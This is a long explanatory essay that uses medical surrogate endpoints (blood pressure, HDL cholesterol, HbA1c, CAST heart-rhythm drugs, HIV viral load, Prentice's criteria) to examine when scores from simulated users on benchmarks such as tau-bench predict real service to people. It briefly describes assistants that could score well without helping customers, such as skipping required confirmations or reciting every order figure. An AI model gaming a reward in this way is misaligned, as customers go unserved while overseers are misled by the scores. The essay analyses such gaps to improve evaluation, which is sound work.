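# When success with simulated users predicts real alignment with people

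## Surrogate endpoints, simulated users and what links them

An AI assistant is a language model that holds a conversation and, increasingly, acts on the user's behalf, for example by looking up an order, changing a flight or issuing a refund. Before releasing a new version, many developers test it in conversations with a second language model, called a simulated user or user simulator, which writes the user's side. A program scores the conversations, and the developers take a higher score as a sign that the new version will serve real users better.

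Medicine has relied on this kind of inference for decades. Trials that wait for patients to fall ill or die are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner and use it to infer the effect on illness or death. This inference has sometimes held and sometimes failed badly, and statisticians have worked out conditions that distinguish the two cases. Much of what they learned also applies to simulated users, with one complication that medicine mostly avoids.

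### Blood pressure and stroke

The true endpoint of a trial is the outcome that matters in itself. In medicine this is how a patient feels, functions or survives, a wording that Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, adopt from the US National Institutes of Health. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use instead because it is faster, cheaper or easier to obtain. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, add that there must be scientific evidence for expecting the surrogate to predict the treatment's effect on the patient.

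Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. Few people can feel whether their pressure is 150 or 140, but they have reason to care because high pressure leads to strokes and heart attacks.

*Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) collects the results of 18 trials, including the SHEP trial of 1991, which measured both blood pressure and strokes. The SHEP researchers gave 2,365 people, most of them elderly, a treatment that began with the drug chlorthalidone, and gave 2,371 others a placebo. Over four and a half years, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 12.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) more in the treated group than in the placebo group. The treated group had 106 strokes, compared with 163 in the placebo group.

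A treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that an intervention causes, and SHEP measured two. The effect on the surrogate was 12.4 mmHg. The effect on the true endpoint was about 2.4 fewer strokes per hundred people, a relative reduction of 35 percent. Both differences can be attributed to the drug because only chance decided who got it.

Suppose that researchers test a new drug, measure only blood pressure, and find a drop of 12 mmHg. If they conclude from this that the drug prevents strokes, which they didn't count, they are making a surrogate inference. A great deal of evidence supports this inference for blood pressure. In *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021) pooled the individual records of 344,716 people from 48 trials and found that a reduction of 5 mmHg lowered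 the risk of stroke by 13 percent. US regulators accept blood pressure as a "validated" surrogate, which means that a company can win approval for a drug in a defined context without a further study of the clinical benefit, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016). The group also warns that a marker can correlate with an outcome across patients and still fail to predict how a drug will affect that outcome. For example, some drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that predict sudden death but markedly raised mortality.

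Surrogate endpoints let researchers run shorter, smaller trials. SHEP needed more than 4,700 people and several years to detect a difference of 57 strokes, whereas one trial that Manyara and colleagues use as an example measured blood pressure two months after randomisation. Surrogates are therefore common, and estimates of the share of trials that use one as the primary outcome range from 20 to 78 percent, depending on the disease and the definition.

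### A conversation with a simulated customer

Researchers at the company Sierra released τ-bench ("tau-bench") in 2024 to test customer-service assistants for an online shop and an airline. For the shop, they created 115 tasks, a policy document, a set of software tools, and a mock database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The paper *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) includes one of these tasks in full, which shows how the parts fit together.

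The task begins with an instruction hidden from the assistant. It describes a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, receives this instruction and writes her opening message. After each reply from the assistant, it writes her next message based on the conversation so far.

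The assistant has the policy document, tools that read the database, and tools that change it, for instance by returning items from a delivered order. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei Davis cannot have both things she asks for. The assistant has to notice the conflict, work out the two amounts, report them, and carry out the option she prefers.

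When the simulated customer has nothing more to ask, it emits a stop signal and a program computes the score. The program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, in this case a return of the water bottle with the money credited to a particular card. It also searches the assistant's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is a product,

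r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the database matches and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Either factor is otherwise 0, so a single failure brings the whole score to 0. A score of this kind, which a program computes by rule at the end of a test conversation, is an automatic reward.

Such a rule works only if each task has exactly one right ending. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran draft instructions, read the transcripts, and rewrote any passage that let the simulated customer give different answers, for example about how to pay. They ran each shop task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. They also acknowledge that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An assistant that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and still score 1.

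Later benchmarks have kept this design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated user its own tools, including a mock phone on which it can switch off airplane mode when the assistant asks. In March 2026 Sierra extended the series to voice and knowledge tasks, and Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer who has a predefined goal with an assistant that has tools, using tasks that span several services.

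Developers like these tests partly because they are cheap. In the first version of the τ-bench paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) put the average cost of a task at 38 cents for the assistant and 23 cents for the simulated customer, and nobody had to recruit, schedule or pay a participant. The conversations can also run overnight and in parallel. Mistakes such as a refund to the wrong account are harmless because they change only a mock database.

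Repeatability matters as much, because a developer can measure an assistant's consistency by sending it the same simulated customer with the same complaint repeatedly. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all attempts. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75 percent but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or about 54 percent. In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25 percent. Such a figure would be hard to get from real customers, because they would remember their earlier conversations.

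### A refund assistant

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a support assistant to handle refunds. It can look up orders, send money back, arrange replacements, or pass the customer to staff. The developers rewrite its instructions so that it settles claims with fewer questions, then test both versions on the same 200 simulated conversations. The old version earns the reward in 140 conversations and the new one in 156, so the treatment effect on the surrogate is 8 percentage points.

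The true endpoint is whether the assistant served the customer's goal. A customer with a cracked kettle might want a refund to a card that still works, or a new kettle before the weekend, and in either case not to have to write again a week later. To measure the effect on this outcome directly, the shop would have to randomly assign real customers to the two versions and follow up on what happened to them.

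In work with simulated users, an assistant is aligned to the extent that it serves the goals of the people who use it. Some other uses of "alignment" in AI research concern whether a very capable system would pursue aims that its makers never intended. An aligned assistant need not grant every refund, since it also works for the shop and some customers ask for refunds they have no right to. A prompt and honest refusal that gives the reason serves these customers about as well as the policy permits. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which put people in the customer's role on τ-bench. Their questionnaire had a separate answer for cases where policy ruled out the request and the assistant correctly told the participant so.

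Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the medical vocabulary to AI products by treating each product change like a clinical trial. His example is a support assistant much like this one. The offline test checks whether a reply resolves the request correctly under the company's policy. The outcome of interest is whether the problem stays solved for seven days, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact. The terms apply to simulated users as follows.

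| Role | Medicine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A drug | A change to the assistant: a new model, prompt or training method |
| Surrogate endpoint | A marker, such as blood pressure | A benchmark score with simulated users |
| True endpoint | The patient's outcome, such as stroke | Whether a real user's goal was served |
| Direct test | A randomised clinical trial | A randomised experiment with real users |

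The last row needs a caveat, because companies run many experiments with real users but often record engagement or revenue as the outcome. Schultzberg lists both alongside the resolution rate. A shop's revenue can rise because refunds have become harder to get, so an experiment that records only revenue involves real people but does not measure the true endpoint.

### The two substitutions

The table also omits the main difference between the two fields. In SHEP, researchers measured blood pressure and later recorded strokes in the same people. The surrogate replaced only the outcome, whereas a test with simulated users replaces both the outcome and the person. A language model writes what someone with a cracked kettle might write, and a program checks a database against an answer key.

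In this respect the test resembles a drug experiment in animals. Researchers who give a compound to mice and measure tumour size must infer both survival from tumour size and effects in people from effects in mice. Good evidence for one inference does not support the other.

A language model that replaces the human user makes mistakes in the role. Barres and colleagues report that the simulated user had an error rate of 40 percent on the τ-bench shop tasks, with critical errors at 12 percent. On their new telecom tasks, where a mock phone constrains what the simulated user can do, the figures were 16 and 6 percent. Even a simulator that followed its instructions perfectly could write unlike any real customer. Zhou and colleagues tested directly how closely simulated users resemble real ones by running the τ-bench tasks with 451 people.

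Substituting the outcome means measuring a score instead of whether the user's goal was met. τ-bench can have an answer key because the person who wrote the task also invented the goal. A Princeton listing, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, notes known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the keys are not always right. A service with real customers has no key, as Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, and usually relies on another language model to judge the transcript. Im scored 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench both ways, and the model's verdict agreed with the benchmark's score in only 56.2 percent of cases. At least one method must often be wrong about whether the assistant succeeded.

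Zhou and colleagues distinguish two roles for simulators, generating the user's messages and evaluating the result. Some tests use a single model for both. When the same model plays the customer and then rates the service, its blind spots can affect both the conversation and the rating.

The refund assistant can go wrong through either substitution. If the simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, the new version's habit of asking fewer questions does no harm in the test, but real customers who leave the number out may get a refund for the wrong order. That failure comes from substituting the person. Substituting the outcome can lead to a failure even if real customers behave exactly as the simulated ones do. For example, the assistant may return the money to the original card, as the answer key requires, when the customer has since closed that account. The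 benchmark gain is 8 points in both cases.

An experimenter can tell these cases apart by undoing one substitution at a time. The first step is to replace the simulated customers with real people and keep the automatic reward. If the score changes, the simulator is probably the cause. The experimenter can then ask those people whether they got what they came for, and any disagreement between their answers and the reward suggests a problem with the scoring.

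Replacing the person also limits which methods researchers can use. In a drug trial, they can check whether the patients whose blood pressure fell further also had fewer strokes. Schultzberg observes that offline tests of AI products have no natural equivalent, because the test scores the assistant's output while the outcome happens to a user who was never in the test. The shop can instead compare treatment effects. If it has tried twenty changes on simulated customers and then on real ones, it has twenty pairs of effects and can check whether the changes that raised the score also left more customers with what they wanted.

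## How treatments improved a marker and failed patients

A shop that compares twenty pairs of effects may find that its benchmark is misleading. Medicine has a standard account of the possible reasons, which the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out in 1996 in "Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?" in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They drew it as a set of small diagrams, which lecture slides on the University of Washington website reproduce.

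In the best case, the disease harms the patient only through the surrogate, and the treatment acts on that path before the surrogate. Any benefit to the patient must then show up in the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets diagrammed four ways this can fail. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that is not on the causal path to harm. The disease may harm the patient through several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may work through a path that bypasses the surrogate. Or the treatment may affect the patient in ways unrelated to the disease.

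Investigators can count deaths but cannot observe the causal paths behind them, so matching a failed trial to a diagram requires some argument, and more than one diagram may fit. Each route also suggests a way the refund assistant could do well with simulated customers and badly with real ones. These are hypotheses, and testing them requires comparing simulated users with real people.

### A marker off the causal path: HDL cholesterol

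High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have less coronary heart disease. Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, describes how this correlation led to a drug. Researchers had found that some people in Japan with extremely high HDL cholesterol had a genetic deficiency of a protein called CETP. This protein moves cholesterol from HDL particles to others, including the low-density (LDL) particles that promote heart disease, so a drug that blocked it might protect the heart. The review *Obicetrapib* also mentions supporting research in Copenhagen, in which people with less active variants of the CETP gene had fewer major cardiovascular events and deaths.

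ILLUMINATE, a double-blind trial of the CETP blocker torcetrapib, enrolled 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk, all of whom took the statin atorvastatin. The investigators randomly assigned 7,533 to take torcetrapib as well and 7,534 to take a placebo. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 34.2 mg/dl, or 72 percent, with torcetrapib and by 0.5 mg/dl with the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). LDL cholesterol fell by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and hardly changed with the placebo.

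The investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, when 1.2 percent of the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 0.8 percent of the placebo group. The college's summary lists 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib and 35 with placebo, and 40 deaths from other causes with torcetrapib and 20 with placebo, for a total of at least 89 deaths compared with 55. Major cardiovascular events were also more common with torcetrapib, at 6.2 percent compared with 5.0 percent.

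The failure of higher HDL to help patients needs a separate explanation from the increase in deaths. Rader points out that the transfer torcetrapib blocks is probably the main route by which HDL cholesterol returns to the liver for disposal. In a study he cites, torcetrapib slowed the turnover of HDL but did not change the amount of cholesterol products that patients excreted. HDL may therefore have risen because it was leaving the blood more slowly, without the body removing any more cholesterol.

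Two other trials also suggest that raising HDL in this way does little for the arteries. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, used ultrasound to examine the arteries of 1,188 patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 61 percent but did not slow the growth of fatty deposits. The second trial tested dalcetrapib, one of four CETP blockers that had reached outcome trials when the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* was written. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 31 to 40 percent, compared with 4 to 11 percent for the placebo, but did not reduce cardiovascular events. We would expect these results if HDL cholesterol is largely a by-product of whatever protects people.

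But a marker off the causal path can explain only why a treatment didn't help. If torcetrapib had changed only a by-product, the two groups would have died at the same rate. The most likely cause of the excess deaths is a side effect, which is Fleming and DeMets's fourth route. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mmHg over the year in the torcetrapib group and by 0.9 mmHg in the other group. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that earlier trials had shown a smaller rise in blood pressure. Rader attributes these changes to torcetrapib itself, because other CETP blockers do not raise blood pressure, and thinks the changes probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths.

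Some of the results do not fit the explanation that torcetrapib did harm by raising blood pressure. Among patients on the drug, those whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate (0.9 percent) than those whose blood pressure rose less (1.5 percent). Deaths were more common in patients whose potassium fell. High aldosterone lowers potassium, so the hormone may have done harm in some way other than by raising blood pressure. Neither higher blood pressure nor higher aldosterone readily explains why deaths from noncardiovascular causes doubled. These included 24 cancer deaths and nine infection deaths among patients on torcetrapib, compared with 14 and none among those not taking it. Rader raises the possibility that blocking CETP alters HDL particles in a way that weakens the immune system, which would mean the harm came from the drug's intended action.

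The disagreement continued after 2007. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot fully explain the harm. If the cholesterol changes had helped as much as the theory predicted, the side effects would have had to cancel a very large benefit as well as cause the harm. The argument has some force against the theory that HDL protects, although the review misreports the 25 percent rise in cardiovascular events as a rise in deaths, and 550 days may be too short for much of the predicted benefit to appear. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Torcetrapib + statin can improve blood sugar in diabetics*, the trial's own investigators came to favour side effects as the explanation and wrote of "mounting circumstantial evidence" for it. Then Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, found the harm only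 in patients who took 10 mg of atorvastatin, which neither explanation obviously predicts. Those patients' risk of death was 2.68 times as high with torcetrapib as without it.

Rader notes that within the torcetrapib group, patients whose HDL rose more had fewer major cardiovascular events. An analyst who saw only these patients might have concluded that the drug was working, but it increased such events overall. Statisticians call this combination the surrogate paradox. Partly for this reason, guidance for NICE, the body that advises on which treatments Britain's health service should fund, warns against relying only on associations across patients. Weir and Taylor quote the passage, which cites Fleming and DeMets.

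For the refund assistant, an off-path marker might be whether its messages state the right amounts of money, which is part of a τ-bench-style score. Helpful conversations usually include these amounts, so this part of the score correlates with good service. But a new version that recites every figure on the order could score higher without helping customers any more.

### One path among several: blood glucose

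Glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, reflects a person's average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Among people with type 2 diabetes, a level one percentage point higher is associated with 18 percent more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14 percent more deaths. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes Study Group, 2008) gives these figures in its report of the ACCORD trial. Before the trial, guidelines recommended near-normal glucose for some patients, but no large enough trial had tested whether aiming for it prevented heart disease.

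ACCORD tested a treatment strategy in which doctors could use whatever combination of drugs they judged best. It randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk, at 77 centres in the United States and Canada, to one of two targets. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 percent and the standard group for 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Within a year, median HbA1c fell from 8.1 percent to 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group, and it stayed at those levels.

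After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients (5.0 percent) in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 (4.0 percent) in the standard group. The study group calculated that this was one extra death for every 95 patients treated. The data are compatible with anything from a 1 percent to a 46 percent increase in the risk of death. The safety committee still judged that the harm outweighed any likely benefit, and the intensive treatment ended 17 months early.

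ACCORD is the best example here of a marker on one path among several, because part of the expected benefit did appear. In the intensive group, 3.6 percent of patients had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 4.6 percent in the standard group. But 2.6 percent of the intensive group died from cardiovascular causes, compared with 1.8 percent of the standard group. DeMets warns in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical endpoint and not with others, and in ACCORD two heart-related outcomes moved in opposite directions. Glucose probably does lie on a path to heart attacks, but measuring it did not reveal the strategy's other effects on patients.

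Hypoglycaemia, in which blood glucose falls dangerously low, was the obvious suspected cause, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Episodes that needed medical help occurred at a rate of 3.1 percent a year in the intensive group and 1.0 percent in the standard group, and *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, still says the trial's harms are thought to be related to hypoglycaemia. But the committee that classified the deaths found only one in each group that hypoglycaemia had probably caused. A later analysis, cited in *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes*, found that among patients who reported a severe episode, annual mortality was higher in those on standard treatment.

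*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010) reanalysed the ACCORD data and linked the excess deaths to HbA1c that stayed above 7 percent. The patients in danger may therefore have been those whose glucose remained high despite intensive treatment, and very low glucose may not have caused the deaths. But this comparison was not randomised, and patients whose glucose does not respond to treatment may be sicker in other ways.

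A second trial, ADVANCE, gives some reason to think that patients with the same glucose reading can have different prospects depending on how doctors achieved it. Its intensive group also reached 6.4 percent, but deaths in that group were 7 percent lower than in its comparison group, a difference that chance could explain. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the two trials. The ADVANCE patients had started at 7.2 percent, so their level had less far to fall, and 2.7 percent of the intensive group had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 16.2 percent in ACCORD. The ACCORD investigators found no clear explanation for the excess deaths in their trial, but they list the speed of the fall, the size of the fall and interactions between drugs among the possible causes.

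A correct refund is likewise only one thing a customer may need. The new version might complete more refunds correctly, which does help, but handle replacements or explain refusals worse than before. If most of the 200 simulated conversations end in a refund, the score would rise even though many real customers got worse service.

### Effects that bypass the marker

None of the three trials shows a treatment that works without moving the surrogate marker. Such examples should be few, because companies seldom pay for a large trial of a drug that failed to shift the marker in a small one. If the drug would have saved lives in some other way, nobody finds out. Relying on surrogates can lead researchers to reject good treatments as well as approve bad ones, but mistaken rejections leave far less evidence.

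DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that how patients feel, function or survive often depends on many factors, and a single marker is unlikely to reflect all of them. A treatment can also cause harm that doesn't show up in the marker.

Suppose the refund assistant starts telling customers how many days the money will take to arrive. This might spare real customers some worry and a second message to the shop. But the simulated conversation ends when the refund goes through, so the score would stay the same, and the developers might drop the change as useless.

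### Harms of the treatment's own: irregular heartbeats

The clearest case of a treatment itself harming patients led to the FDA-NIH group's warning about heart-rhythm drugs. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these beats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saves lives.

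The trial's design makes its result unusually hard to explain away. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, each patient first took a drug in an open-label phase while doctors adjusted the treatment, and the investigators kept only patients who responded on the surrogate. They then randomly assigned these responders to keep taking an active drug or to take a placebo. Because both groups consisted of responders, the selection could not by itself have produced a difference between them.

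Of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The death rates were 8.3 percent and 3.5 percent, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and five on placebo.

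As in ILLUMINATE, a by-product marker would not produce this result. The extra beats may well be more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, but then suppressing them would have no effect on survival. The drugs must have caused harm in some other way. Suppression may even have done some good that a larger harm outweighed, since a randomised trial measures only the net effect.

When the investigators published their final analysis, it was still unclear how the drugs did harm. They found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and new heart attacks, so a doctor watching for milder signs of trouble would have had no warning. Of the deaths from other heart problems, 11 on the drugs and three on placebo followed a new heart attack with shock, a failure of the circulation. This is consistent with the drugs making new heart attacks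 deadlier, but the numbers are small.

Testing of a third drug, moricizine, continued after the other two were stopped. In the follow-up trial, CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with three of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The long-term phase showed no benefit. Rhythm disturbances caused death or cardiac arrest in 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo. Because all three drugs failed to help, bad luck with one molecule is a less convincing explanation here than it was for torcetrapib.

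The refund assistant could have a similar fault. Suppose a new version makes the customer confirm the order number, the item and the reason before every step. If a simulated customer confirmed them every time, the assistant would reach the right database entry more often, but some real customers would get annoyed, give up halfway and not get their refund.

### Why HIV viral load earned trust

Viral load is the concentration of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. Researchers now routinely use it as the main measure of success in HIV drug trials, and *Nevirapine-Based Regimens in HIV-Infected Antiretroviral-Naive Patients* calls it "a globally accepted endpoint". Illness and death from HIV accumulate slowly over many years, so the usual practical case for a surrogate is strong, but that case doesn't show whether viral load is a good one.

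HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, comes close to the favourable case in Fleming and DeMets's diagram. HIV does most of its damage by multiplying and destroying immune cells. The drugs act by stopping it from multiplying, so when they succeed, viral load falls. Viral load is therefore a step between the drug's action and the patient's illness, whereas HDL cholesterol only seemed to be one.

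Researchers could check viral load against AIDS and death in the same trials, because in the 1990s many participants in HIV trials still developed AIDS or died during follow-up. Treatments that suppressed the virus more strongly, including the first combinations with a protease inhibitor, also kept more people alive and free of AIDS. This was evidence about the effects of treatment, which the correlation between HDL and heart disease did not provide. A plausible biological explanation was not enough, since doctors also had one for HDL and for irregular heartbeats.

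*Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* says researchers must formally establish a viral measure as a statistical surrogate, using criteria fixed in advance, before they make it a trial's primary endpoint. It counts suppression of HIV, and similar measures for hepatitis B and C, among those chosen as surrogates. For faster infections such as COVID-19 and Ebola, the candidate is how quickly the virus clears. Each measure has to suit the course of the infection, so the success of viral load in HIV does not automatically carry over to another virus.

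Researchers also had to settle what counts as suppression. In the first decade of HIV trials the target was fewer than 400 copies per millilitre, because the tests could detect nothing lower, as *Resistance Analyses of Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors within Phase 3 Clinical Trials* explains. Later tests could detect 50 and then 20 copies. Most trials that companies run to win approval use a threshold of 50, while a large American research network uses 200. The nevirapine review reports that getting below 50 copies predicts lasting control of the virus better than getting below 400 or 500. This supports the stricter threshold, but lasting control is also a measure of the virus, so the finding adds little to the evidence that suppression keeps people well.

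Viral load also doesn't measure the drugs' side effects. A drug could suppress HIV completely and still damage the liver, so the nevirapine review analysed serious adverse events separately from suppression. Even with this well-supported surrogate, researchers also need to measure side effects to detect the kind of harm that killed patients in CAST.

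## Whether the surrogate carries the whole effect: criteria within one trial

HIV viral load became a trusted surrogate partly because it is a step between the drug's action and the patient's illness. Statisticians call it individual-level surrogacy when a treatment affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate. The first formal criteria for this date from 1989, and researchers can at least try to check them with data from a single trial.

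### The 1989 definition and its criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a measure as a surrogate endpoint if a test of the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect on the measure is also a valid test of no effect on the true endpoint. The definition concerns only whether there is an effect. Prentice considered asking for information about its size too, but thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

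Under this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart disease in another way. Similarly, a benchmark score might be a surrogate for a change in how the refund assistant checks order numbers but not for a change in its tone.

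To make the definition usable, Prentice derived conditions that imply it. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, with T = 1 if the event occurs. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, write the central condition for this simple case as

P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S).

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't improve our prediction of their risk. In SHEP, people with a systolic pressure of 145 would have the same risk of stroke whether they reached it on chlorthalidone or on the placebo. For the refund assistant, customers whose conversations earn the reward would get what they wanted equally often under the old and new versions, and the same would hold for customers whose conversations don't earn it.

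The condition works because the overall risk under a treatment is an average over the surrogate's values:

P(T = 1 | Z) = Σₛ P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

The central condition removes Z from the first factor. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, Z drops out of the second factor, so the treatment cannot affect the true endpoint T. Any treatment that affects T must therefore also change the surrogate.

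To infer in the other direction, from an effect on S to an effect on T, researchers also need S to predict T. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four criteria: the treatment affects S, the treatment affects T, S predicts T, and T does not depend on the treatment once we know S. The paper also shows that a treatment can affect S without affecting T when S has more than two levels. In its invented data, 20, 50 and 80 percent of patients have the event at the three levels of S. The treatment moves many patients from the middle level to the two extremes, but 56 percent of patients have the event in both the treatment and control groups. Prentice had excluded such cases by assumption, and thought the assumption would usually be harmless.

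A correlation between surrogate and outcome is evidence for only one of the four criteria, that S predicts T. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* diagrams a case in which a treatment changes both the surrogate and survival, but the two effects are unrelated. CAST is one example of why correlation alone is not enough. Buyse and Molenberghs give another from AIDS, where patients whose CD4 cell counts drop die sooner, but the drop is not a valid surrogate for survival.

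The central condition is hard to meet even when the surrogate is a stage of the same disease. Prentice discusses whether trials of mammography could count diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. But it must also be narrow enough that, among women who do have one, screening makes no difference to that risk. The rule for the refund assistant's reward has a similar problem. If the rule is lenient, conversations that earn the reward will vary in how well they served the customer. If it is strict, conversations that fail to earn the reward will vary in the same way. In either case, a new version of the assistant could change how well customers are served without changing the score.

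### The proportion explained

The fourth criterion requires researchers to show that no treatment effect remains after they adjust for the surrogate. A trial can refute this by finding a remaining effect, but failing to find one proves little, because a small trial would probably miss it. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

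PE = 1 − βₛ / β.

A surrogate that carries the whole effect has a proportion explained (PE) of 1. Freedman and colleagues calculated the PE for a trial in which 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 130 of 1,888 men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 168 of 1,918 on the placebo. The treatment effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261, and it shrank to −0.131 when they adjusted for each man's cholesterol after one year. The PE was about 0.50, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

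This interval is useless in practice, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, because β is in the denominator and was only about twice its standard error in this trial. They recommend an effect at least four times its standard error, but even that may not be enough. They calculated the chances for a surrogate that explains the whole effect, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. With an effect of four standard errors, a trial would have a 92 percent chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters.

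Buyse and Molenberghs point out a more basic difficulty, which is that researchers who could estimate the effect on the true endpoint that precisely would not need a surrogate. Their example is a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on a vision chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. The two were closely related, with an odds ratio of 19, and interferon roughly doubled the odds of each (odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.93). Yet the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

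As these intervals suggest, the proportion explained can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not a true proportion. In *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) show that it also depends on how much the surrogate varies between patients. They construct a case in which the surrogate and the treatment together predict every patient's outcome exactly, yet the proportion explained can take any positive value.

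Researchers still use the measure. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* adopts a version of it and notes that it is undefined when the treatment has no overall effect on the outcome. This is a serious gap for anyone testing an assistant, because developers especially need to detect changes that raise the score but do nothing for users.

### Principal stratification

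Another approach, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, classifies people by how the treatment would change their surrogate. Each person has two potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and people with the same pair form a principal stratum. Since the treatment cannot change which stratum a person is in, comparing treated and untreated people within a stratum gives a causal effect. According to Weir and Taylor, Frangakis and Rubin required what they called causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome T only in people whose S it also affects. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that, for a good surrogate, the treatment should also have some effect on T in the strata where it changes S. But a trial reveals only one of each person's two surrogate values, so researchers need some way to fill in the other, in addition to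 random assignment and the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. They may assume that the treatment never lowers the surrogate, or that measurements from before the trial predict the missing value well. The trial's own data cannot fully confirm either assumption.

### The surrogate paradox

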